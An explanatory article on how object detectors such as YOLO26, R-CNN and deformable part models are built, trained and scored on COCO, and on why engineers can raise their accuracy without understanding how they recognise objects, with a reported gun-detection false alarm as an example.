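# Why engineers can push object detectors to high accuracy without understanding how they recognise objects

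## What an object detector does and what it means to understand one

An object detector finds the objects in an image and names them. It takes a photograph or a frame of video and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An image classifier gives only one label to the whole image. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras use detectors.

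Nearly all detectors today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses millions of constants, called weights, which a computer sets by training the network on images that people have labelled. Engineers have made detectors more accurate year after year in this way, but for most detectors they still cannot say what internal steps the network uses to tell a car from a van.

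### From pixels to boxes

A computer receives a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue values at every pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) transforms these grids layer by layer. Its basic part is the filter, a small block of weights, often three pixels by three. In an operation called convolution, the computer lays the filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, then slides the filter along and repeats.

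A 3×3 filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in its middle column and 1 in its right column can detect vertical edges in a greyscale image. At each position, the filter's values are multiplied by the pixels beneath them and the products are added. Over a plain wall, where all nine pixels have the same value, the sum is 0. Over an edge where the left and middle pixels are 0 and the right pixels are 1, the sum is 3. The sums from all positions form a new grid that marks where the image changes from dark to bright, from left to right.

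That grid is called a feature map, the learned filter that produces it is called a channel, and each number in it is called an activation. A layer can have hundreds of channels. The network also passes every sum through a fixed function, which in many designs turns negative numbers into zero. Without this function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

Filters in the second layer slide over the feature maps of the first, not over pixels. A three-by-three filter that covers 256 maps has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights, and each multiplies the output of a filter in the layer below. A person can tell at a glance what the edge filter above detects, but not what a filter ten layers up detects, because its weights mean something only in combination with the filters in all the layers below. Engineers used to design such features by hand, but modern detectors learn them during training.

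The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family includes some of the most widely used detectors. Its members share a layout that *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) describes as standard: a backbone, a neck and a head. In *YOLO26*, Hidayatullah and Tubagus (2026) traced this layout through the source code of the detector of that name, which Ultralytics released in January 2026. The backbone extracts features. Several of its layers move their filters two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the feature maps and makes them coarser with depth. The neck enlarges the coarse maps and stacks them with finer ones. It also includes some attention, an operation that combines information from distant parts of the image. The head turns the result into boxes and class scores, with separate branches for small, medium and large objects.

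Limberg, Melnik and colleagues (2022), in *YOLO*, describe YOLOv4, an older member of the family. The network takes an image of 416 by 416 pixels and produces three output grids, of 52 by 52, 26 by 26 and 13 by 13 cells. Every cell predicts three boxes, each starting from a different template shape. A box consists of 85 numbers: four for its position and size, one for the confidence that it contains an object, and 80 for the possible classes. The three grids together have 3,549 cells, so the network computes 10,647 candidate boxes for every image, regardless of how many objects it shows. Nearly all of them get a confidence close to zero, and the software discards them.

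### Overlap and duplicate boxes

Several neighbouring candidate boxes often cover the same object. To find these duplicates, the software measures how much two boxes overlap, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so their IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

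Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this measure to remove duplicate boxes. It sorts the boxes of one class by confidence, keeps the top one, and deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit. It then repeats with the most confident box left. With a limit of 0.5, NMS would treat the two boxes above as one object and delete the less confident one. NMS can also delete a correct detection when two cars stand so close that their boxes overlap by more than the limit.

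YOLO26 can run without NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the head, trained on the same backbone and neck. The first produces 8,400 candidates for a 640-pixel image. During training, each labelled object is matched with up to ten candidates, so duplicates are likely and this version needs NMS to remove them. The second version matches each object with exactly one candidate and is trained to give the rest low confidence. In use, the software keeps the highest-scoring boxes, up to 300, without computing an IoU. The second version's accuracy is 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than the first's on the usual 100-point scale.

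### Training

A detector trained from scratch starts with random weights, so its first boxes are nonsense. To improve them, the training program uses a loss, a formula that compares the network's outputs with the labels and returns a single number that is larger when the match is worse.

Limberg and colleagues explain that, for YOLOv4, the program first converts each labelled box into target values. It finds the cells at the object's centre and selects the template boxes whose IoU with the labelled box is above 0.3, or the best one if none qualifies. The selected boxes get a target confidence of 1, along with the labelled position and class. Every other candidate gets a target confidence of 0. The loss then adds up penalties for misplaced boxes, wrong classes and wrong confidences. In YOLO26, the total loss is a weighted sum of the losses from the two versions of the head. During training,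 the weight on the version with duplicates falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and the weight on the other rises by the same amount.

In gradient descent, the program calculates a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the weight drops by 0.02. The small version of YOLO26 has 9.5 million weights, and the program adjusts them all after each batch of 128 images. Practical methods refine how the step is computed, but the principle is the same. Nobody writes down what a car looks like. People supply the images, the labels, the layout and the loss, and the program computes the weights from them.

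### COCO and average precision

Most comparisons between detectors use COCO, short for Common Objects in Context. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" to avoid neatly framed pictures of single objects. The images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, an earlier collection. Paid workers spent more than 70,000 hours labelling the images, and eight people checked each image for the classes present.

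COCO's classes result from many small decisions. Children aged four to eight named the things they saw around them, and the researchers voted on a list of 272 candidates and kept 91. The 2014 release covers 80 of these. Lin and colleagues left out hats and shoes because there were too many of them, doors and windows because their boundaries were hard to label, and desks because workers confused them with dining tables. A detector trained on COCO can output only the classes it was given, so it cannot label a door.

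The standard score is average precision (AP). To compute it for one class, a program ranks all the detector's predictions for that class by confidence and marks each as right or wrong. A prediction is right if its IoU with a labelled object of that class reaches a chosen threshold and no higher-ranked prediction has already been matched to that object. At any given rank, precision is the share of predictions down to that point that are right, and recall is the share of labelled objects they have found.

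Suppose the test images contain four cars, and the detector makes five predictions.

| Rank | Prediction | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | right | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.60 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after a smoothing step called interpolation: at each level of recall, the program takes the best precision available at that level or any higher one. Up to a recall of 0.25 the best precision is 1. From there to 0.75 it is 0.75, thanks to the fourth prediction. Beyond 0.75 it is 0, because the detector never found the last car. The area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.625. (COCO's own program samples the curve at 101 points and would return 0.629.)

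AP depends on the order of the list. If the first wrong prediction had ranked above all the right ones, AP would be 0.5625. The second wrong prediction doesn't lower AP, because it comes after the last car the detector found. Someone using the detector with a low confidence threshold would still get the false alarm.

COCO's main score repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results over thresholds and classes. Intel's user guide *FPGA AI Suite* (2024) explains that this is done so that detectors with better-placed boxes score higher. The predicted box in the example above, which misses its car by 20 pixels, has an IoU of 0.67, so it counts as right at the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 and as wrong at the other six. Papers usually multiply the final number by 100.

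A detector's score applies only to the images it was tested on. Lin and colleagues took a detector that used hand-designed features and had been trained by others on PASCAL VOC, and tested it on both PASCAL and COCO. Its average precision (AP) over the same 20 classes was 29.6 on PASCAL and 16.9 on COCO. The AP calculation uses only the detector's boxes, class names and confidences and the images' labels, so two detectors that work in entirely different ways inside can have the same AP.

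### Three kinds of knowledge

People who say they understand a detector may mean different things. They may know its construction: the layout, the loss, the training images and the training procedure. They may be able to predict its behaviour, meaning which boxes it will return for images it hasn't yet processed. Or they may know its mechanism, the steps by which channels and weights turn the pixels of a car into a box labelled "car".

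A complete list of the weights is not a mechanism in this sense. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes the goal as a "compressed and human-interpretable set of steps or principles" that lead from input to output. AP gives a little knowledge of a detector's behaviour, but only on average and only for images like those in the test.

Engineers can know how a detector is built without knowing how it will behave. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that scans footage from school security cameras for guns. In November 2026 four students sued the company, along with police and school officials in Baltimore County, Maryland. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports their account that, one evening in October 2025, police officers with drawn guns handcuffed and searched them outside their school after the software mistook a bag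 of Doritos for a firearm. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the software gave the bag a confidence of 90 per cent and Omnilert's human reviewers passed the alert on. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are true, building the software did not enable the company to foresee this mistake.

A laboratory experiment shows the same thing with ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier whose details are all public and which also serves as the backbone of many detectors. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) repainted photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for training classifiers, in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. This mostly preserved the objects' outlines but not their surfaces. The network's top five labels included the correct one for 92.9 per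 cent of the original photographs but only 16.4 per cent of the repainted ones. No one would have predicted the second figure from the network's published design or its score on the original photographs.

The mechanism is even harder to discover. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They understand this code and teach it to students. After training, they can also inspect every weight and activation, but they write that "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog".

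A long dispute over classifiers supports them. The dispute is about whether CNNs recognise things mainly by shape or by texture, a much coarser question than what mechanism they use. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, while 77.9 per cent of ResNet-50's matched the texture. For years many researchers took it as settled that CNNs rely mainly on texture.

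Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that a preference between clashing cues need not show what a network relies on in ordinary pictures. They instead removed one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62 per cent after the same shuffling, so networks with the same architecture can differ in how much they rely on local shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, then criticised the clashing images themselves, because people often disagreed about which texture an image was supposed to show.

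Four months later, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reversed the answer again in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They pointed out that shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing does. They therefore measured how far each kind of damage blurred the differences between 16 categories and compared only cases with similar damage. They also replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the image. All five CNNs they tested now lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed than when shape was. The comparison is fairer, but they measured damage using hand-built image features, and a different measure could reverse the result again. All of these researchers could download or train the networks and run any test they liked.

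There may be no short mechanism to find. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe, where a player who follows three rules can't be beaten, with the board game Go, where nobody has found a compact set of rules that plays well. They suspect that recognising objects is more like Go, because the visual world is full of particulars that no rule sums up. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* is more hopeful, arguing that some description shorter than the full list of weights ought to exist, though nothing guarantees that it will be satisfying. Neither side has a proof. Even if there is no complete mechanism to find, there may be partial ones, and one of those might be enough to explain a particular error.

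Engineers can improve an object detector without understanding how it recognises objects. Lillicrap and Kording note that a finished network's weights are of little use beyond the task it already performs, but its architecture, loss and learning rule help people build other networks. An engineer can change the architecture, loss or learning rule, retrain the network and compare the scores.

Engineers can benefit from a change even when the explanation behind it is doubtful. Geirhos and colleagues argued that a backbone that relied on shape should suit detection, since boxes follow the outlines of objects. They trained ResNet-50 on ordinary and repainted photographs together, trained it further on the ordinary ones, and used it as the backbone of a detector, Faster R-CNN. The detector's AP on PASCAL VOC, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, rose from 70.7 to 75.1. But a backbone trained on repainted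 images alone, which classified images by shape rather than texture 81 per cent of the time, gave an AP of only 70.6. That backbone was also a poorer classifier, which may have lowered the detector's score, so the result does not refute the idea, but it leaves the reason for the 4.4-point gain open.

Why can engineers raise a detector's accuracy knowing only how it is built and how it scores, and what do people lose by not knowing how it recognises objects? The bag of Doritos gives some idea of the loss. An average over thousands of images is little help to a school dealing with one false alarm. Its staff would want to know what about the bag caused the detection, and what else their students carry that could do the same.

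## R-CNN replaces hand-designed features with learned ones

Before 2014 the leading object detectors relied on features that people had designed. R-CNN ("Regions with CNN features") instead used features that a neural network had learned, and it was far more accurate. Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in November 2013 and presented it at a conference the next year. Whether engineers gave up understanding to gain this accuracy depends on how well anyone had understood the older detectors.

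### Edges and movable parts

Many older detectors began by computing histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe an image by its edges. Dalal and Triggs published the method in 2005. A program divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and keeps nine totals for each cell, one for each of nine directions spaced 20 degrees apart. At each pixel, it subtracts the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's, and the upper neighbour's from the lower neighbour's. If the differences are 30 and 40, the brightness changes with a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50, in a direction about 53 degrees from the horizontal. The program then adds the 50 to the cell's total for the nearest of the nine directions.

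The program then divides the totals by the overall strength of the edges in and around the cell, so that dim and bright photographs can be compared. It does this once for each of four overlapping blocks of cells, which gives 4 × 9 = 36 numbers per cell. An engineer can say what each number means, for example how strongly the brightness changes at about 60 degrees in this cell compared with its surroundings. Opposite directions share a total, so a dark car on a pale road gives roughly the same numbers as a pale car on a dark road.

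The best-known detector built on HOG was the deformable part model. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, by Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, represents an object with a coarse "root" filter for the whole object and six finer filters for its parts. These filters slide over the HOG numbers just as a CNN's filters slide over a feature map. Each part has a preferred position relative to the root, and moving away from it lowers the detection score.

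score = root response + sum over parts of (part response − displacement cost) + constant

At the start of training, the penalty for moving a part is 0.1 times the squared distance from its preferred position. For a part three cells to the side and one cell below, the penalty is 0.1 × (3² + 1²) = 1, so the program moves it there only if its filter's response rises by more than 1. Training then adjusts the penalties along with the filters. Each class has two such models, for example one for bicycles seen from the side and one for bicycles seen from the front, and the program uses the higher score.

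People designed HOG and the scoring formula, but they did not choose the parts. The training images had boxes only around whole objects. A program placed six rectangles over the areas of the root filter with the largest positive weights, and training then refined the parts. In a model for people, two of the parts ended up on the head and the right shoulder, although nobody had labelled either.

### How R-CNN works

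Ross Girshick, one of the part model's designers, also led the work on R-CNN. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes how they built it from existing components. A program called selective search groups neighbouring pixels that look alike and proposes about 2,000 boxes per image that might contain an object of any kind. R-CNN stretches or squeezes the contents of each box, plus a narrow border, to 227 by 227 pixels and runs them through a CNN.

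This CNN has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, in which every output depends on every number in the previous layer. It turns each box into 4,096 numbers. For each class, a linear classifier multiplies these numbers by its own 4,096 weights and adds the products to get a score. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicate boxes.

PASCAL VOC had too few labelled objects to train a network of this size well. Girshick and colleagues therefore started with a network trained to classify about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, which have labels but no boxes. They replaced its 1,000-class output layer with one for PASCAL's 20 classes and "background", then continued training the network on proposed boxes. In this stage, known as fine-tuning, a box counted as a car if its IoU with a labelled car was at least 0.5. Finally, they trained the 20 linear classifiers on the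 network's outputs.

At a single IoU threshold of 0.5, R-CNN had an AP of 53.7 on the VOC 2010 test images, compared with 33.4 for the part model. A detector with the same box proposals but hand-designed features had 35.1, so the proposals explain little of the gain.

| AP on VOC 2007 | Part model | R-CNN, no fine-tuning | R-CNN, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, boxes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 58.2 | 58.9 | 71.0 | 74.2 |
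| Cat | 23.0 | 51.4 | 60.7 | 67.6 |
| Bottle | 27.3 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 36.8 |
| Mean of 20 classes | 33.7 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 58.5 |

The last column includes a correction that Girshick and colleagues added after sorting R-CNN's false alarms by type. Badly placed boxes around real objects made up a far larger share of the false alarms than with the part model, so the researchers trained a formula to shift and resize each box. Knowing what kind of mistake the detector made was enough for them to remove many of the mistakes.

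R-CNN had an unfair advantage over the part model because it also trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) trained the same network without them, starting from random weights and using about 13,000 labelled objects from VOC 2007. Its AP was 40.7, still seven points above the part model's, so learned features were better even without ImageNet, although most of R-CNN's gain depended on it.

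AP also rose, from 58.5 to 66.0, when Girshick and colleagues replaced the original network with a 16-layer one and fine-tuned it in the same way. Later detectors such as the YOLO family dropped the separate proposals and linear classifiers but kept the learned features.

### Removing layers and looking at single units

Girshick and colleagues also wanted to know what the network had learned, so they removed its top layers and trained the linear classifiers on the outputs of the layers below. Before fine-tuning, removing the last layer eliminated 29 per cent of the network's weights and raised AP slightly, from 44.7 to 46.2. Removing both fully connected layers left only 6 per cent of the weights, yet AP was still 44.2. Fine-tuning, however, added 9.5 points to the full network's AP but only 3.1 to that of the convolutional layers alone. Girshick and colleagues inferred that the convolutional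 layers hold general-purpose features and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the upper layers how to combine them for PASCAL's classes.

The experiment shows which layers contain useful information, but not what that information is. To find out, the researchers picked single units in the last convolutional layer, ran about 10 million proposed boxes through the network, and looked at the boxes that activated each unit most strongly. One unit responded to people, another to text, and others to red blobs, shiny reflections or triangular structures with windows. One responded to both dogs' faces and arrays of dots.

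Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that even if the ten boxes with the highest activations all show cats, the unit may ignore most other cats. A real cat detector would respond to nearly all cats and hardly anything else, so they treated each of the layer's 256 channels as a detector and computed its AP. Only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a channel that came close to being a real detector.

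They then counted how many channels a linear classifier needed for each class. For cars, two channels gave half the performance of all 256. Reaching 90 per cent took 25 channels for cars and 80 for birds, boats and tables. Information about cars was therefore spread over many channels, most of which had no obvious connection with cars.

They also tested the effect of removing information from the activations. Keeping only whether each channel was active at each position, and not how strongly, lowered detection AP from 47.6 to 45.7. Keeping the strength but not the position lowered it to 25.4. So the classifiers depended much more on where in the box a channel responded than on how strongly. None of these experiments showed how the channels compute their responses from the pixels.

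### Training needs an error and its slope

R-CNN could improve without such an explanation because training does not use one. For example, suppose a unit with a single weight outputs the confidence that a box contains a car. If the input is 2 and the weight is 0.1, their product is 0.2, which the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns into a confidence of 0.55.

The label says that the box does contain a car, so the confidence should have been 1. A common loss for this case is the negative logarithm of the confidence. Its slope with respect to the weight has a simple form:

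slope = (confidence − target) × input = (0.55 − 1) × 2 = −0.90

With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 − 0.1 × (−0.90) = 0.19. The same input now gives a product of 0.38 and a confidence of 0.59, so the detector has become slightly better at recognising this car.

The calculation uses no information about what the input stands for. The input of 2 could be a response to wheels, windscreens or the grey road under the car, and the weight would change by the same amount. Over many images, the weight grows if the input tends to be high when the label is "car" and low when it isn't.

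Weights in lower layers change in the same way. Suppose the input of 2 is the product of an earlier weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4. By the chain rule, the slope for the earlier weight is the error times the later weight times the activation, or −0.45 × 0.1 × 4 = −0.18. The earlier weight therefore moves from 0.5 to 0.518. This procedure, called backpropagation, works for any number of layers, as long as a program can compute the derivative of each one.

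People supply knowledge of cars through the labels. But labelling only requires them to point out the cars in an image, which they can do without being able to explain how they recognise a car.

Ideas about vision can still help engineers choose a network. Girshick and colleagues noted that HOG roughly resembles what cells do in the first visual area of the primate cortex, while recognition happens several stages later. This suggested to them that features computed in several stages might work better. But this theory is about vision in general and doesn't explain what distinguishes a car from a van.

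R-CNN's developers settled many details by comparing scores. One was the overlap with a car, measured as IoU, below which the linear classifier should treat a box as a negative example. They tried thresholds from 0 to 0.5 and chose 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 lowered AP by five points, and a threshold of 0 lowered it by four. Stretching boxes to fit the network's input, with a 16-pixel border, beat the alternatives by three to five points.

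The R-CNN researchers first fine-tuned the network using the definition of positive and negative examples that had suited the linear classifiers. The results were much worse than with the looser definition they then adopted. They looked for a reason only after making the change, and hypothesised that fine-tuning needs more positive examples. The looser definition supplies about 30 times as many.

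The part model also learned its weights by gradient descent. In the version Felzenszwalb and colleagues describe, the program picks a random example, computes its score and shrinks all the weights a little. If the score isn't right by a safe margin, the program also adds a multiple of the example's HOG numbers to the weights if the example shows the object, or subtracts that multiple if it doesn't. Like backpropagation, this rule contains no theory of cars.

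### How well people understood the older detectors

Agrawal and colleagues wrote that HOG has an intuitive interpretation, while researchers had little idea what the layers of a CNN represent. The individual numbers in HOG are easy to interpret, but knowing what they measure did not tell researchers which parts of a detector made it accurate or what it would mistake for a car.

Most researchers thought that the deformable part model owed its accuracy mainly to its movable parts, as its name suggests. Divvala, Efros and Hebert (2012) had believed this too, and they tested it in *How important are "Deformable Parts" in the Deformable Parts Model?* by changing how the model divided a class into subcategories. Their starting version had six per class, based on the shape of the objects' boxes and on left and right views. They instead used 15, which a program formed by grouping objects that looked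 alike.

The original model, with its movable parts, had a mean AP of 32.3 on VOC 2007. Removing the parts lowered this to 27.3, but replacing the old subcategories with the new ones raised it back to 30.9. The new subcategories and movable parts together gave 34.6, so parts still helped, especially for people and sofas. But researchers had used the model for years without knowing that better subcategories, a less celebrated piece of the design, could make up for most of the accuracy lost by removing the parts.

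Engineers also relied a lot on trial and error to design features. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) attributes most of a decade's progress in detecting pedestrians to better features, which it says were mainly made by hand in this way.

*Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2012) examined HOG itself, using a method called HOGgles (short for "HOG goggles") that turns HOG numbers back into a picture. Many images share the same HOG numbers, so no formula can recover the original exactly. The program used about a million image patches to learn roughly 1,000 pairs, each a small picture and its HOG numbers. Given new HOG numbers, it looks for a few pairs whose HOG numbers add up to them in some proportion, then combines those pairs' pictures in the same proportion.

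Vondrick and colleagues made pictures from the HOG numbers of false alarms in which the part model had high confidence. In one, the model had labelled a patch of water as a car. Nothing in the photograph resembles a car, but the picture made from its HOG numbers does. The same happened where the model had mistaken parts of buses for chairs and cherries for people. The part model received only the HOG numbers, and in those numbers the water and a car were alike. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that more training images or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove such errors.

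To check whether people could read the pictures, they took 2,000 boxes around objects in PASCAL images and asked paid online workers to name each object from the picture alone. Guessing among the 20 classes would be right 5 per cent of the time. Three workers judged each box, and they were right 38.3 per cent of the time. With the standard diagram of HOG, which researchers looked at every day, they were right only 19.1 per cent of the time. Doctoral students in computer vision knew exactly how HOG was computed, but they did little better with the diagram, at 23.3 per cent.

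In a larger study, Vondrick and colleagues had people classify boxes in place of the detector. For each of several classes, they collected about 5,000 boxes that the part model had scored highly, about a fifth of which contained the object. Workers saw only the HOGgles picture of each box and answered whether it showed the object. The researchers scored each box by the share of 25 workers who answered "yes", so they could compute precision and recall for people as they would for a detector.

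Workers tied with the part model on cars and did slightly better on chairs. They did slightly worse on people, perhaps because humans readily see human figures in vague pictures. When workers judged chairs from the original photographs, they were almost perfect. Vondrick and colleagues considered people close to an ideal learning algorithm, so to them the tie suggested that the part model was already using nearly everything in HOG that could help it detect cars.

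The study was limited to boxes that the part model had already selected, so it did not test the cars that the model missed. The workers also saw reconstructions, which can lose detail that HOG contains. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) brought out finer detail with a far slower method that ran for days on a picture. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) obtained much better reconstructions with a neural network and concluded that HOG holds surprisingly rich information. With sharper reconstructions, the workers might have beaten the part model.

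A reconstruction can also add details that are not in the HOG numbers. HOGgles often coloured grass and sky correctly, although HOG does not record colour, because the program had learned which colours usually go with such textures. Some of the "car" in the water may have been added in the same way. But the part model gave the water a high score without using HOGgles, so the HOG numbers did match the model's filters for cars.

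HOG loses information, partly through normalisation, the division that makes dim and bright photographs comparable. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) compared HOG with SIFT, another hand-designed description of edges, and found that HOG's heavier normalisation discards more of the image.

Replacing HOG while keeping the rest of the part model tests more directly whether HOG was limiting its accuracy. In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) trained part models on the output of the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet network. These were significantly more accurate than part models trained on HOG. The result supports Vondrick and colleagues' diagnosis, although the learned features again benefited from ImageNet's photographs.

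The same work also showed that the part model can be rewritten exactly as a CNN. Its root and part filters become convolutional layers, and the search for each part's best position becomes a form of pooling, an operation that keeps the highest response in a neighbourhood. The part model was therefore a small neural network that used HOG in place of its lower layers.

Both the part model and R-CNN compute a box's final score by adding up weighted numbers. With the part model, an engineer could split a car's score into contributions from particular edge directions in particular cells, plus a penalty for moving the parts. With R-CNN in 2014, the engineer could split the score just as exactly into contributions from the 4,096 numbers that those layers produce, but would not know what most of the numbers measured.

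Engineers had never had an explanation of why such a sum should be high for cars and low for everything else. They had the complete definition of HOG and every weight in the part model, but they were still surprised when the model detected a car in a patch of water with high confidence.

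## How YOLO26 and RF-DETR were improved

Engineers still improve detectors much as the R-CNN researchers did, by changing something, retraining the network and comparing scores. YOLO26 makes nine changes to an older detector, one after another, and reports the score after each. RF-DETR trains a single network whose layout can be varied afterwards, and uses a program to score 6,468 versions of it. Both drew on knowledge of training and computer chips, but neither used an explanation of how a network recognises objects.

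### Nine changes to YOLO11s

Jocher and colleagues started from YOLO11s, the small version of the YOLO detector that Ultralytics released in 2024. Each row of the table includes all the changes in the rows above it. YOLO26 has a "dense" head, which needs NMS, and a "one-to-one" head, which doesn't. The times are for one image on an Nvidia T4 chip.

| Change | AP, dense head | AP, one-to-one head | Time (ms) |
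|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 47.0 | – | 2.5 |
| Simpler box prediction | 46.4 | – | 2.3 |
| L1 loss | 46.6 | – | 2.3 |
| New rule for small objects (STAL) | 46.8 | – | 2.3 |
| Extra attention layer | 47.0 | – | 2.5 |
| One-to-one head | 47.0 | 46.4 | 2.5 |
| Loss that shifts between the heads | 47.2 | 46.7 | 2.5 |
| New optimiser (MuSGD) | 47.6 | 47.1 | 2.5 |
| Earlier training on Objects365 | 48.0 | 47.4 | 2.5 |
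| Search for better settings | 48.6 | 47.8 | 2.5 |

YOLO11s predicts how far each side of a box lies from a grid point inside the object. For each side, it outputs 16 numbers, converts them into probabilities for distances of 0 to 15 grid steps, and averages the distances, weighted by these probabilities. If 3 steps and 4 steps each have a probability of one half, the result is 3.5 steps, or 112 pixels on the coarsest grid, where a step is 32 pixels. YOLO26 outputs the four distances directly, so it needs 4 numbers at every position instead of 64. Making this change to the smallest version of YOLO11 removes 12 per cent of its weights and 20 per cent of its arithmetic, which matters on cheap chips.

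The simpler prediction lowered AP by 0.6. Jocher and colleagues regained 0.2 with an L1 loss, a penalty proportional to the gap between the predicted and labelled distances. The rule for small objects and an extra attention layer in the neck recovered the rest. The attention layer also cancelled the earlier gain in speed, so after these four changes the detector was about as accurate, large and fast as YOLO11s.

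In a second test, Jocher and colleagues trained the YOLO26s design from scratch with and without the 16-way probabilities. Leaving them out raised AP by 0.3 points on 640-pixel images and by 1.3 on 1,280-pixel ones, whereas the same change had lowered AP by 0.6 points in a closely related detector. A row in such a table measures the effect of a change in combination with everything else in the detector at that stage, so the number may not carry over to another design.

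Jocher and colleagues attribute the second result to the limit of 15 steps. On the coarsest grid, this limit keeps each side of a box within 480 pixels of its grid point, so no box can be wider than about 960 pixels. Some objects in 1,280-pixel images are wider than that, and AP for large objects in those images rose by 2.2 points. But it also rose by 1.0 point in 640-pixel images, where nothing is 960 pixels wide. In these smaller images, the limit could matter only at grid points far from an object's centre, or on the finer grids, where the steps are shorter. Jocher and colleagues did not test whether it did.

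The advantage of the one-to-one head is practical, because engineers who put a detector on a phone or a camera no longer have to run NMS there. (Some chips' software can't run the new head's own selection step, and for those the export program falls back on the dense head.)

An optimiser, such as ordinary gradient descent, is a rule that turns slopes into changes to the weights. Muon, an optimiser that engineers had used to train language models, treats the changes to a layer's weights as a matrix. A few patterns of change usually dominate this matrix, and Muon rescales all the patterns to about the same size. If the matrix had 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Muon would turn both numbers into roughly 1. MuSGD mixes Muon's changes with those from ordinary gradient descent.

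MuSGD is better supported by evidence than most of the other changes. It added 0.4 points in the table, and a detector trained from scratch with it reached 47.4 after 500 passes through COCO, compared with 47.0 after 600 passes with the ordinary rule. It also improved image classifiers of five sizes by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Training the detector first on Objects365, another collection of labelled photographs, added a further 0.4 points.

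### A rule for objects under 8 pixels

During training, a program matches each labelled object with the candidates that should learn to find it. It considers only candidates whose grid point lies inside the object's box. On the finest grid the points are 8 pixels apart, so a box less than 8 pixels wide or high can fall between them. A box of 6 by 6 pixels placed at random has a 6/8 × 6/8, or 56 per cent, chance of containing one. If the box contains no point from this grid or the coarser ones, the object has no candidate and the network trains as if it were not there.

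Anyone who reads the training rule closely can find this fault without looking inside a trained network. Jocher and colleagues corrected it with Small-Target-Aware Label Assignment (STAL). When selecting candidates, the program treats any box width or height under 8 pixels as 16 pixels. A 6-by-6 box becomes 16 by 16 and contains four points of the finest grid. The program still trains the candidates to predict the original 6-by-6 box.

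To choose the enlarged size, Jocher and colleagues compared three values.

| Enlarged size (pixels) | AP | AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|
| No enlargement | 46.6 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 46.6 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 46.8 | 29.6 |
| 32 | 46.5 | 28.3 |

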